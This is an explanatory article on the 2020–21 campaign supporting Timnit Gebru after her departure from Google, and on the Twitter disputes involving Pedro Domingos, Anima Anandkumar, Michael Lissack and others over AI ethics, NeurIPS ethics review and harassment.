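# The #ISupportTimnit campaign and the Twitter disputes with Pedro Domingos and other critics, 2020–21

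## What was the #ISupportTimnit campaign, and how did it grow?

#ISupportTimnit was an online campaign in support of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of artificial intelligence and who, until December 2020, co-led the Ethical AI team at Google. Her employment ended on 2 December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a research paper on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Gebru said that Google had fired her; Google said that she had resigned. Supporters published an open letter on her behalf and spread its hashtags on Twitter, the social network now called X. By 15 December about 6,900 people had signed. A smaller group of critics, of whom the computer scientist Pedro Domingos was the best known, used the same network to attack Gebru's conduct, her research and her defenders.

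### Gebru, the Ethical AI team and the paper

Gebru grew up in Ethiopia in an Eritrean family, came to the United States as a refugee and earned a doctorate at Stanford in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, showed that commercial software for detecting gender from faces worked almost perfectly on white men but poorly on Black women. She also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit for Black researchers in the field. In September 2018 she joined Google to co-lead the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had set it up the year before. The team had about a dozen members. Simonite (2021) writes in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that its main job was research, though Mitchell also wanted it to influence Google's products.

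In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper with one of Bender's graduate students, Mitchell and three more members of the Google team. The resulting paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", known as the Stochastic Parrots paper, brought together earlier findings on how much energy such models consume and how hard it is to know what biases lie in text collections too large for anyone to read. It contained no new experiments. The title compares the software to a parrot, which repeats language without knowing what it implies.

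According to Simonite, Google's internal reviewers had already cleared the paper when Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting on 19 November. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by 27 November. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply that asked how she might revise the work. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

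On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to prepare her team. The same day she sent a sharply critical email to an internal list for women in Google Brain, the company's AI laboratory. The following night Kacholia rejected the terms and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing that email. Much of this detail comes from Gebru's memory and notes, but neither side disputes the outline. Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, reported that Gebru and the company both traced her departure to the request to withdraw the paper. Six months later, it was still unclear to Simonite who at Google had first objected to the paper, and why.

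### From a tweet to an open letter

That night Gebru tweeted, "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies," and added that Google had cut off her work account. Jeff Dean was the head of Google's AI research. Kacholia had sent the message that ended Gebru's job, and Gebru later told MIT Technology Review that she could not imagine Dean starting the process and had been surprised that he even signed off on it.

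The tweet became a national story on Thursday 3 December. Gebru gave an interview to Bloomberg, Dean sent staff his own account, and the New York Times and the Washington Post both ran articles. Platformer published Gebru's full email to the women's list in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. The open letter went up on the publishing site Medium late that day under the title "Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru", according to TechTarget's *Hundreds support former Google AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru*.

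The letter came from the Medium account of Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind the 2018 walkout by thousands of Google employees over the company's treatment of women. Bruce Hahne, a former Google employee who ran a newsletter for critics of the company, described how people signed it on 6 December in Alphabet Workers' *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*. Google staff signed through an internal page. Everyone else emailed their name and affiliation, preferably from an institutional address, with "support" in the subject line. Hahne thought it almost certain that former employees ran the account and had organised the petition, but he offered no evidence.

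The signatories accused Google of racism, gaslighting, research censorship and "a retaliatory firing". They warned that the dismissal "heralds danger for people working for ethical and just AI", especially people of colour at Google (NPR, 2020). They also noted how few Black women the company employed. TechTarget quoted the letter as saying that Black employees made up 1.6% of staff, but Paul's *Thousands of Google Employees Back Fired AI Researcher in Open Letter* quotes the same sentence with the word "women" included. Paul's version matches Google's diversity report for 2020, which put Black employees at 3.4% of its US staff and Black women at 1.6%.

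The letter's three demands were modest beside its accusations:

- Dean and the others who had rejected the paper should meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they reached the decision.
- Google should explain to the public what had happened.
- Google Research should commit itself without reservation to research integrity and academic freedom, with clear guidelines on how it would review papers.

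The three demands did not include giving Gebru her job back. Hahne, who supported her, complained that they all amounted to asking Google to "do better" and put no outside pressure on the company.

#ISupportTimnit stood in the title of the letter, so people who shared the title on Twitter shared the hashtag as well. Supporters often paired it with #BelieveBlackWomen, which widened the claim from one researcher's case to the disbelief that, in their view, Black women meet when they report mistreatment. A variant, #IStandWithTimnit, echoed the letter's opening words. Well-known people spoke up under their own names too. Buolamwini said the firing "severely undermines" Google's credibility on AI ethics. Samy Bengio, Gebru's own manager, who according to Hahne had no advance notice of the decision, wrote publicly that he stood by her.

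Hahne's explanation for how quickly this happened is a campaigner's account, but it fits the order of events. The first articles followed Gebru's tweets, which named a person and gave a reason. The release of her email led to a second round of articles because reporters could now quote it. The petition led to a third round and gave sympathetic strangers a simple way to show support.

### The signature counts

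The press measured the campaign by its signatures. These are a better measure than tweets because each signature came with a name and an affiliation, while one person can tweet a hashtag many times and opponents can use it too. Signatures are still an imperfect measure, since the organisers preferred institutional email addresses from outsiders but did not require them.

Reports give "more than 1,400" both as the total number of signatures and as the number from Google employees alone. Kahn counted more than 1,400 signatures in total by mid-morning Pacific Time on Friday 4 December, nearly 600 of them from Google. TechTarget's undated article gives the split as 591 and 823, which adds up to 1,414 and so must describe nearly the same moment. But BSS (2020), carrying an AFP report, put the number of Google employees alone at more than 1,400 that Friday, and SBS's *Google researcher Timnit Gebru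 wrote a staff email about ‘marginalised voices’* paired that figure with a total above 3,300. Both can be right if the letter was spreading fast, and a Guardian headline that day gave more than 1,200 Google workers, which is between the two Google counts. Paul's article is also undated, but its total matches the "over 4000" that Hahne reported on 6 December. People of Color in Tech (2020) gives the count for 10 December.

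| Date (2020) | Google staff | Outsiders | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December, mid-morning | 591 | 823 | 1,414 | Kahn; TechTarget |
| 4–5 December | over 1,400 | about 1,900 (by subtraction) | over 3,300 | BSS; SBS |
| About 6 December | over 1,600 | 2,512 | over 4,100 | Paul |
| 10 December | 2,278 | 3,114 | 5,392 | People of Color in Tech |
| 15 December | over 2,600 | 4,300 | over 6,900 | MIT Technology Review |

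Nearly half of the signatures came in the first two days or so. Google employees made up about two-fifths of the total throughout, a high share for a public petition against their own employer. Towards the end, between 10 and 15 December, people outside Google supplied roughly four in five of the new signatures.

### The June 2020 dispute with Yann LeCun

Gebru had been at the centre of a large Twitter argument less than six months earlier. On 20 June 2020, Twitter users were sharing output from PULSE, a Duke University model that turns blurred photographs into sharp ones. It had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Another academic called this a lesson in the dangers of biased AI. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Facebook and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that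 the model had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* recounts the quarrel. Gebru answered LeCun that she was "sick of this framing" and that biased data sets alone did not explain the harms of machine learning. She pointed to scholars, several of them Black women, who had explained this at the field's conferences, including one who did so at a conference LeCun presided over. LeCun replied in a long thread that his remark had concerned only one particular model and that he had not meant to blame data alone for all bias.

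By then the two nearly agreed on the technical point. The Duke team added a note to its paper conceding that the image generator it relied on produced white faces much more often than others. Researchers at Google also supported Gebru's wider argument, including Dean, who urged people to see that bias goes beyond data.

The quarrel over manners kept growing. LeCun had ended the thread by suggesting that Gebru avoid an emotional reply, which many women in the field took as sexist, according to a VentureBeat column sharply critical of LeCun. On 25 June LeCun tweeted admiration for Gebru's work and regret that "the way I communicated here became the story". Gebru rejected this as an apology that admitted no fault, and called the episode part of "a pattern of marginalization". LeCun objected to "the linguistic codes of modern social justice". That Sunday he left Twitter, asking people to stop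 attacking one another, and especially to stop attacking Gebru. Synced's reporter thought far too many of those who joined in had simply attacked LeCun or Gebru.

The December disputes followed the same pattern, as a disagreement about research turned into one about who was entitled to speak and in what tone. People who had taken sides in June plausibly carried their view of Gebru into December, though this is hard to document. The sides were also not fixed. Dean had backed her argument in June, but she named him in her December tweet.

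### What followed at Google and in Congress

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded within a week, promising in a memo to staff on 9 December to look into how Gebru had come to leave (Jercich, *Google CEO weighs in on AI ethicist's controversial departure*). A week later, the remaining members of the Ethical AI team sent Pichai demands that went well beyond the open letter. They wanted Gebru back in a more senior post (WCLK, 2020) and Kacholia removed from their chain of command (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*).

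On 17 December news broke that nine Democrats in Congress had also written to Pichai. Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden led the group, which included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker. Alphabet Workers' *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru* lists the lawmakers' three concerns: bias in large language models, corporate influence over AI research, and the lack of diversity at Google. The lawmakers asked Google for a plan on each, its current rules for reviewing research, and details of its inquiry into Gebru's exit.

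The inquiry ended in February 2021. Dean told staff by email that he was sorry the company had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity", but he did not apologize for the decision itself. Google still maintained that Gebru had resigned. Simonite lists three accompanying changes. Google would count progress on diversity in top executives' performance reviews. Marian Croak, a Black engineering executive who had earlier asked to read the Stochastic Parrots paper, took charge of the company's responsible AI teams. Researchers would get firmer guidance on the company's "goals and priorities", which a Google source said meant involving lawyers and product teams more in papers on sensitive or commercial subjects.

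Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 after she used a script to collect notes from her work email. People inside the company said the notes documented alleged discrimination. On 19 February she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her (Fortune, 2021). The company said she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential business documents.

The campaign plainly produced the signatures and some press coverage, since several articles were about the letter. Its other effects are hard to separate from those of other pressures. Pichai made his promise when some 2,000 employees had signed, but also after a week of hostile headlines and open anger among Google's researchers, and any of these might have been enough. The members of Congress cited MIT Technology Review's reporting, which suggests that journalism influenced them at least as much as the petition did. Hahne had proposed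 on 6 December that supporters seek statements from two other members of Congress, and he later counted the letter to Pichai as one of his ideas come true, but he showed no link between his proposal and that letter.

Google's changes seem to have done little to meet the open letter's demands. The signatories had asked for academic freedom, but Google supervised sensitive research more closely. The diversity measure addresses a complaint in Gebru's email, that nobody at Google was accountable for its diversity record, more directly than it addresses any of the letter's demands.

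David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned publicly over the company's treatment of Gebru, and Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant in protest at its treatment of her team. Both were responding to Google's actions and might have done the same without the hashtag. A speaker's biography of Gebru at MIT Technology Review credits her firing with starting the labour movement that led to the first union of tech workers at Google. That is a large claim for a biographical note, and Hahne, who looked for signs of organised labour in the campaign's first days, found no visible contribution from any group inside the company.

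Reviewers accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper for a 2021 conference on fairness in computing, and it still appeared there under four names. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists them as Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell.

In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent body that she modelled on her Google team and on Black in AI. She did not return to a technology company. On 30 September 2026 she became one of four recipients of the year's Right Livelihood Award, an international prize based in Stockholm. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence".

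## What did Pedro Domingos and Anima Anandkumar fight about?

Pedro Domingos became Gebru's best-known critic on Twitter, but he first joined that month's arguments over whether NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, should reject papers on ethical grounds. His chief opponent was Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher who had campaigned two years earlier to change the conference's name. Within about a week, their argument had moved from peer review to the conference's old name, and then to each other's character and institutions. Domingos began tweeting about Gebru only partway through, on 11 December.

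Domingos joined the University of Washington in 1999, wrote *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, and retired in 2020 as professor emeritus. Anandkumar, born in Mysore, India, was a professor at Caltech and directed machine-learning research at the chip maker NVIDIA. Early in 2020 her research team had shown that algorithms could follow online conversations as they developed, a step towards spotting trolls automatically. She said she had learned from the work "just how ugly trolling can get", as Ticehurst reported in *Anandkumar Training Algorithms to Spot Online Trolls* (2020).

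### The ethics review

During the NeurIPS conference of 6–12 December 2020, Domingos tweeted that it was "alarming that NeurIPS papers are being rejected based on 'ethics reviews'", according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. He asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias in such reviews, and since when scientific conferences had policed the ethics of technical papers.

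The conference introduced two new rules that year. Authors had to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. The organisers also wrote in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", for example if it created or reinforced unfair bias, or if its main purpose was harm or injury. One organiser explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* that the ordinary reviewers would judge only the technical contribution. If someone flagged a paper, a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics would also have to approve it.

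In practice the ethics reviewers saw very few papers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to them. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. According to the program chairs' report, quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the original technical reviewers and several layers of senior organisers also took part in assessing the rejected papers.

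Domingos was therefore right that ethics reviews had led to rejections, although only four, at a conference that receives thousands of submissions. As for his question "since when", several conferences on computer networks already reserved the right to examine whether a paper was ethically sound. In 2015 one of them, SIGCOMM, published a study of internet censorship with a warning attached, because the researchers had collected data through thousands of people's browsers without asking them. But those conferences looked at research on users or their data, and at harm done by the research itself. NeurIPS asked almost every author how their work might affect society in the future, which is a much wider question and leaves more room for political disagreement. Prunkl and colleagues saw real benefits in the impact statements, but one risk they listed was that requiring them might divide researchers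 along political lines and make papers more politicised.

Domingos did not point to a paper that reviewers had rejected for its politics, either in his tweet or in his later essay on the affair. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that people like him lacked "the humility to admit that they do not have skills in qualitative work". She wrote that ethical assessment could be rigorous and applied consistently. Her reply addressed the charge that ethics review is arbitrary, but not what the conference would do about a reviewer with strong political views.

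NeurIPS kept its ethics reviews. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021, according to the organisers' retrospective, and a year later the organisers said the reviews were meant to inform and educate authors, not to punish or exclude them.

### The older quarrel over "NIPS"

For three decades researchers had called the conference NIPS. As part of the campaign to change the name, Daniela Witten, Elana Fertig, Anandkumar and Google's Jeff Dean wrote a position paper, "What's In A Name? The Need to Nip NIPS", and Anandkumar led a petition. The campaigners said the name invited unwelcome puns, and Anandkumar pointed to an unofficial pre-conference gathering called TITS and to T-shirts reading "my NIPS are NP-hard", a play on a term for very difficult computing problems. The Verge reported these examples in *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* (2021). "Nip"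 is also an ethnic slur for Japanese people.

*NIPS vs. NeurIPS*, a guest post by the psychologist Steven Pinker on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, argued against the conference's change of name in December 2019. Pinker wrote that "nip" was not a sexual word, and that if some people made demeaning puns, the conference should condemn the puns and keep an innocent name. He thought that giving up the name treated women as delicate, and that such episodes taught the public to distrust academics on serious subjects such as climate change. In the comments, the mathematician Gil Kalai argued that women's views should count for more on what is insulting to women. Another commenter said that people in the field had asked for an accommodation that took almost no effort, and that Pinker was wrong to call it a surrender.

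Pinker's argument is strongest if the puns were rare and came from a few people whom the organisers could discipline. The T-shirts and the gathering suggest that the joke had become part of the conference's social life, where a code of conduct is harder to apply. But neither fact shows how many women the name put off.

In December 2020, GeekWire wrote that the decision to rename the conference was made "last year", meaning 2019, which appears to be a mistake. Aaronson wrote in his December 2019 introduction to Pinker's post that the name had changed "last year" and that the debate had ended a year earlier. The Verge also dates the campaign to 2018.

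When the conference's name change came up again in December 2020, Domingos called it "a terrible idea" and said that Anandkumar had bullied the board into accepting it. The known means of pressure were a petition and a paper with four named authors, both ordinary ways to persuade a board. A year earlier, Aaronson, who was content with the new name, had made a different complaint, about the treatment of people who disagreed. He wrote that one leader of the campaign smeared opponents as misogynists, though most supporters did not. He also said that researchers had emailed to thank him and Pinker for airing views that they could not voice without risking their careers. His post does not concern the board, and because he did not name the leader or publish the emails, it is not evidence against Anandkumar in particular.

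### The list and the apology

The Verge reports that Anandkumar entered the argument by replying to the ethics-review tweet, while GeekWire reports that her long exchange with Domingos began after the discussion had turned to the conference's name. She wrote that the field needed to get rid of extremists like him if it was to thrive. The discussion then turned to the web search results for "nips", which include pornography. At that point Katherine Heller, who chaired diversity and inclusion for the conference, joined in.

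In *Beating Back Cancel Culture*, a January 2021 essay in Quillette, Domingos says that the "ringleader" of his opponents called him "a full on misogynist and racist", a "shameful bigot" and a "soulless troll", and asked whether he was really human. He also says she called on NeurIPS to ban him and on his department to "expunge" him. The essay does not name her, but it describes her as a Caltech academic who was also research director at a major technology company, which fits Anandkumar. Neither GeekWire nor The Verge quotes these insults, so Domingos's account is the only source for them.

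Anandkumar then published the names of people linked to Domingos's posts. Accounts differ on who was on the list and why, and an older version of Wikipedia's article *Anima Anandkumar* says she never explained how she compiled it.

| Account | Who was on the list | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| The Verge | People who had liked Domingos's posts | A "block list" to "establish accountability on social media" |
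| Domingos in Quillette | People who had liked or retweeted his criticism of her; later in the essay, people who had followed him or liked one tweet | To suggest they were bigots and have them "canceled" |
| Wikipedia's *Anima Anandkumar* | People who had allegedly followed him, or liked or supported his tweets | To "try and change the mind of fanboys of Pedro", especially junior ones |

The difference between liking and following matters, because people often follow accounts they disagree with. The purposes are also hard to reconcile, because blocking a junior researcher ends the conversation needed to change their mind. Domingos's account of Anandkumar's motive is an opponent's interpretation, while the other two rest on words attributed to her. Whatever she intended, the public list exposed the people on it to strangers, and some of them protested that she had included them unfairly. According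 to Domingos, even people on her own side began to turn against her.

Domingos said he was reaching out to Anandkumar's employer to try to curb her "disgraceful behavior". She deleted the list. By Tuesday 15 December her Twitter account was inactive, and on Wednesday she posted "My heartfelt apology" on her blog. The Wikipedia article quotes it: "I am sorry if my actions/words have ever created a threatening environment." She added that she had wanted to change hearts and minds and draw attention to the struggles of women and minorities, and that she would find better ways to do it. The quoted passage is conditional and does not mention the list. She told readers she had closed her Twitter account for her own safety and to ease her family's anxiety.

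Some people on Twitter blamed Domingos for that. *Men in tech are harassing Black female computer scientist* (Goforth, 2021) reports a claim that he and others had bullied another woman into deleting her account. It does not name the woman, though the description fits Anandkumar. Domingos said that Gebru and others had instead defamed, attacked and harassed him.

### How the institutions responded

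NeurIPS put a statement on its home page that named nobody. The organisers referred to "recent discussions taking place across social media" and asked people to consider their effect on colleagues and students. They wrote that conduct contrary to the conference's code "cannot and will not be tolerated". Either side could read that as a rebuke to the other. Heller had been more direct on Twitter. After Domingos turned to the subject of Gebru's exit from Google, Heller had told him that he was violating the code.

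The University of Washington's computer science school responded the same evening in a statement signed by four of its leaders. They criticised Domingos for "engaging in a Twitter flame war belittling individuals and downplaying valid concerns" about AI ethics, and objected "in the strongest possible terms" to labels like "deranged". The word came from a tweet of 11 December, which Blavity's *Male colleagues harass Black female former Googler Timnit Gebru amid Google ouster* reproduces: "There is no oppressor here, only deranged activists." The school asked Domingos to make clear that he was tweeting for himself, but announced no penalty. Ed Lazowska, who signed the statement, told GeekWire that "Pedro is within his rights to tweet."

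In its statement, the school objected to Domingos's language, which a department can criticise without taking a position on AI ethics, and to his dismissal of concerns about technology that harms marginalised groups. The second objection was to his views, so Domingos had some grounds for saying that the school had taken sides in the debate over AI ethics. He accused it of "cowering before the Twitter mob" and said it should have defended his right to speak.

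Stuart Reges, who taught in the same school as Domingos, said that it had "thrown Pedro under the bus". Reges had himself been criticized for a 2018 essay arguing that personal preference largely explains why so few women are software engineers. He thought Domingos had raised serious questions and that his worst offense was using the phrase "deranged activists". Daniel Lowd, a former doctoral student of Domingos, publicly disavowed his comments. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, called it "absolutely essential" to consider the ethical impact of AI research, but said it was "hard to argue with Pedro's observations about online attacks".

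### The Quillette essay

Domingos told his side at length in Quillette, an online magazine that often publishes criticism of the academic left and had also run Reges's essay. He presented the affair as an example of how to defeat cancel culture, a critical label for attempts to have people shunned or punished for their views. He said that he had suffered no formal professional consequences and that his main opponent had apologised and left Twitter.

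Much of Domingos's advice in the essay is defensive: find allies in advance, do not apologise, and keep attention on the issue rather than on yourself. He also advises readers to attack their opponents, to "mock them mercilessly" and "goad them into overreaching", and gives Anandkumar's list as an example of the latter. He writes that he learned the value of this tactic when the list appeared, so the essay does not prove that he set out to provoke it. He tells readers never to descend to insults, but calls his opponents a "mob" and "inhuman fanatics".

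Domingos expected the principle "turn their weapons against them" to be the most controversial. He argues that cancelers will not stop until they fear "the same consequences that they seek to impose on others". He describes watching investors and customers press the ringleader's company to restrain her. He rejects the objection that this makes his side as bad as the other, saying that his opponents target people for their opinions, while his side targets bullying, which is wrong whatever the bully's politics.

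The distinction between views and behaviour is real. It would be wrong for a company to punish an employee for her opinion on conference names, but it might reasonably step in if she published a list of junior researchers for others to avoid. If Anandkumar's employer heard complaints only about the list, Domingos's argument is persuasive.

It is weaker as an account of the whole dispute, because his opponents also said they were objecting to behaviour. Heller invoked a code of conduct, and the university objected to "belittling individuals". By Domingos's own rule, complaints to his department about the word "deranged" were as legitimate as complaints to NVIDIA about the list. He told The Verge that the danger begins "once I get to declare what speech is harmful and what isn't". The same danger arises when one side in a quarrel decides which of the other side's tweets are bullying.

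Domingos and Anandkumar each appealed to the other's institution. Domingos's appeal is better documented because he announced it himself. The evidence for Anandkumar's appeals to NeurIPS and to his department is his account of tweets she later removed. Domingos had already retired, and he writes that her post at a prominent company "made her more vulnerable than me", which he gives as one reason she was a good opponent to take on. That reason concerns how much her employer could harm her, not how she had behaved.

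Domingos writes that he has "no doubt" that an ultimatum from Anandkumar's employer, NVIDIA, forced her to stop and apologise, but he offers no document or witness, so this is a guess. Anandkumar declined to comment to GeekWire and did not answer The Verge, and neither outlet reports any statement from NVIDIA. The timing fits an ultimatum, but it fits equally well with the protests from people on the list, or with the fears for her safety that she gave as her own reason for leaving Twitter.

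Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *Pedro Domingos* (11 February 2021) has a segment of nearly ten minutes headed "Fighting back cancellation with cancellation?", so the objection evidently occurred to people willing to hear him out at length.

### The letter to Communications of the ACM

Domingos had also joined a more restrained effort. On 29 December 2020 he and 21 other academics addressed *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM* (2020) to the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. They wrote of "repressive actions" against scientific research and debate, and gave as examples calls for boycotts, attempts to get people fired and the inciting of mobs against individuals. Such actions, they said, were worst when aimed at students and junior colleagues. They asked the profession to reaffirm three principles:

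- Scientists should judge work on its merit, whatever the researcher's identity or personal views.
- Debate should be free of prior restraint on topics or viewpoints.
- Nobody should suffer harassment or attack over their politics, religion, nationality, race, gender or sexual orientation.

The letter named nobody and mentioned neither Google nor NeurIPS, which probably made it easier to sign. The first signatories included Aaronson and Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner known for work on cause and effect. When the group sent the letter on 8 January 2021, it had 50 signatories, including Edith Cohen, a research scientist at Google. On 27 January the organisers opened it to the public as a petition, *Reaffirm core principles of scientific inquiry*. The petition text mentions no reply from the magazine.

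A supporter of Gebru could have endorsed all three principles, since Gebru too complained of harassment and of restraint on her research. The letter is also hard to reconcile with the Quillette essay, in which Domingos cites it as a sign of progress. Its signatories asked people to settle every disagreement, however heated, "through argument and persuasion", and condemned attempts to get people fired. Domingos did not say that he wanted Anandkumar dismissed, but he recommended making opponents fear for their position at work, which is not persuasion. Most of the 50 signatories may never have expected one of the others to recommend this.

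### What each did later

Anandkumar's absence from Twitter was temporary, according to the Wikipedia article. She became best known for neural operators, AI models that learn physical processes such as fluid flow. Caltech's *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar* credits her with using them to train the first high-resolution AI weather model, which runs tens of thousands of times faster than conventional forecasting. She has since left NVIDIA and co-founded Accelerated Understanding.

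Domingos clashed with his old department again on 1 January 2022, when he tweeted that half of the women on American STEM faculties had been hired ahead of "more qualified men". GeekWire reported that the department called this "meritless, sexist, inflammatory, attention-seeking commentary" and repudiated his views "once again". Dean, a graduate of the department, also condemned the tweet. Domingos called the department's statements cowardice.

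This time he cited data from a 2010 US National Academies report, which found that in electrical engineering women made up 11% of applicants for faculty jobs but received 32% of first offers for tenure-track posts. Those figures show that women who applied did better than men who applied, but not that the women were less qualified. The report suggested that perhaps only the strongest women had applied. Its survey covered hiring from 1999 to 2003 and left out computer science, and the figure of one half cannot be derived from it.

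## Who complained of harassment, and what does the evidence show?

Each side said the other had harassed it. Gebru and her supporters complained about Domingos, another critic named Michael Lissack, and anonymous accounts, some of which sent Gebru racist abuse. Domingos complained that Gebru and others had defamed him and that his opponents had tried to ruin his career. The evidence is strongest against Lissack, because much of the conduct he was accused of took place in public and he explained some of the rest to Zoe Schiffer, a reporter for The Verge. Her March 2021 feature, *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived*, is the fullest account of the complaints from Gebru's side.

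### Domingos and Gebru

In his first tweets about Gebru, on 11 December 2020, Domingos wrote that Google had not censored her paper or fired her. He added that people who "trash" their company's work and threaten to resign should not be surprised when the company lets them resign. He used the phrase "deranged activists" in a tweet the same day without naming anyone, but Goforth, writing in the Daily Dot, took it to mean Gebru and her defenders.

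In a tweet that Blavity reproduces, he also wrote that Gebru "was creating a toxic environment within Google AI" and told readers to "just read the diatribe she sent her group", evidently meaning her email to the list for women in Google Brain. The email shows that Gebru was angry with the company's managers, but it is weak evidence of how she treated colleagues. Within days, her own team was asking Google to bring her back.

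Gebru answered three times that day. She linked to her team's rebuttal of the claim that she had resigned, and when Domingos held to his view, she told him to read it, adding that "it seems you're not interested in facts". He accused her of "insulting" him, which he called "perfect for an ethics researcher". Goforth openly sides with Gebru and makes errors, such as writing that Domingos insisted Google had fired her, when he maintained that she had resigned. But the tweets quoted in Goforth's article match those Blavity reproduces.

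In a later exchange Gebru told Domingos to "go fuck yourself". He replied, "This is how an AI ethicist speaks to a fellow computer scientist." Gebru told Schiffer that she did not regret the words but felt she had fallen into a trap: "He wanted to catch me." Domingos's Quillette essay advised goading opponents into overreaching, which makes her account plausible but does not establish what he intended in this exchange.

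Domingos and Gebru each said the other was obsessed. Goforth estimated that Domingos had tweeted at or about Gebru dozens of times by early February, often joining her threads after a week or more of silence. Dozens of tweets in eight weeks is persistent, but many people post more than that about a public controversy, and the number alone doesn't prove obsession. Goforth called the feud largely one-sided. Domingos said Gebru had started it, but in the exchange of 11 December his tweets came first and hers answered them. Gebru said she had never heard of him until he began tagging her.

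### Michael Lissack

Lissack became known in the 1990s for exposing fraud in the municipal bond market while working at the investment firm Smith Barney. He later pleaded guilty to harassing executives there. He had sent prank emails and encouraged phone calls that tied up the firm's main line. That history makes the 2021 complaints easier to believe, but each still needs its own evidence.

Lissack had no obvious link to Gebru before December 2020, when he read a leaked draft of the Stochastic Parrots paper and emailed his objections to Domingos, whom he did not know. He then published *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), arguing that the paper passed off advocacy as research. Domingos promoted it on Twitter as a "devastating critique". Lissack wrote that his subject was the paper, not Gebru's actions, but disclosed that he thought her separation from Google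 was appropriate. He also described ethics as a process in which people treat others with respect.

He opened a Twitter account in mid-January to promote the critique and posted roughly 2,000 tweets in 17 days, mostly about the controversy. When Gebru posted about Google or her research, he would reply, often tagging Domingos. On 27 January he told her that she was polite only to "sycophants" and that she falsely claimed to be a victim. The next day he wrote that she had lost her job for "insubordination attempted sedition and attempted extortion". Sedition and extortion are crimes, but Google's stated reason was her email to the women's list.

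The Daily Dot overstated this slightly in its sub-headline, which said that one man had tweeted about Gebru "thousands of times", since the account had 2,000 tweets in total. That volume would still have been hard to ignore. On 31 January Gebru wrote that Lissack had created the account "for the purpose of stalking & harassing us". She also blamed people who cited his critique for making his behaviour seem normal.

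Several complaints concern what he did outside those replies. He posted sensitive personal information about a private individual, and later told Schiffer this was "an error". He sent another person a message that included "You have been warned", then wrote to a relative of that person that he had lost patience. Goforth reports a claim that he emailed someone screenshots of their own tweets after they had blocked him.

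In February he reported Bender to the University of Washington for "research misconduct". He told one member of Gebru's former team that she was "next", apparently meaning next to lose her job, and another that their tweets had "crossed a line". After Google fired Mitchell, he wrote her an open letter, and when she tweeted that she had lost her health insurance, he emailed her former co-workers to suggest a plan for her.

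Twitter suspended Lissack on 1 February and restored his account on 9 February. Schiffer reports no explanation from Twitter for either decision. Domingos welcomed him back "after the cancel crowd's failed attempt to expel him". Lissack changed his profile to read "UNCANCELLED!!", made the account private and later deleted it. The suspension did not stop him from emailing Gebru's colleagues in February.

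Lissack gave two different explanations. He told Goforth that his "only goal" had been to show that the paper was poor advocacy and not sound science. He put the full-text downloads of his critique at over 4,000 and added, "Mission accomplished." That goal explains why he sent so many people links to the critique, but not why he sent messages about someone's health insurance or to someone's family. He was more candid with Schiffer about Twitter, describing a "horrible pull" that takes people where they might not wish to go. He said, "I'm guilty. It happened. I'll learn from it." But he also compared his treatment to a witch trial. He said that the person he had warned had organised a campaign to have him banned and that "it had to stop".

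Jeff Dean tweeted on 1 March, "I (and Google) have no connection to Michael Lissack." He wrote that he had seen enough disturbing reports to email Lissack and ask him to "cease contacting people who don't want to be contacted", and that such behaviour had no place in scientific discourse. In the lines Schiffer quotes, Dean did not mention Domingos or the anonymous accounts.

### The anonymous accounts

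Fake accounts were part of the dispute before Lissack joined Twitter. Dynamically Typed's *Google AI ethics crisis updates* reports that in December someone using an AI-generated profile picture posed as a former researcher on Google's ethics team and disputed Gebru's side of the story.

Two later accounts claimed to belong to current Google employees. "Jeff Jeffries" said he worked at Google Brain and used a photograph of a Black man. "Bili Franklin" claimed to be a Latinx product manager. A Google spokesperson told Schiffer that neither person worked there. A real employee could still have used an invented name, but nobody had reason to believe that one ran either account.

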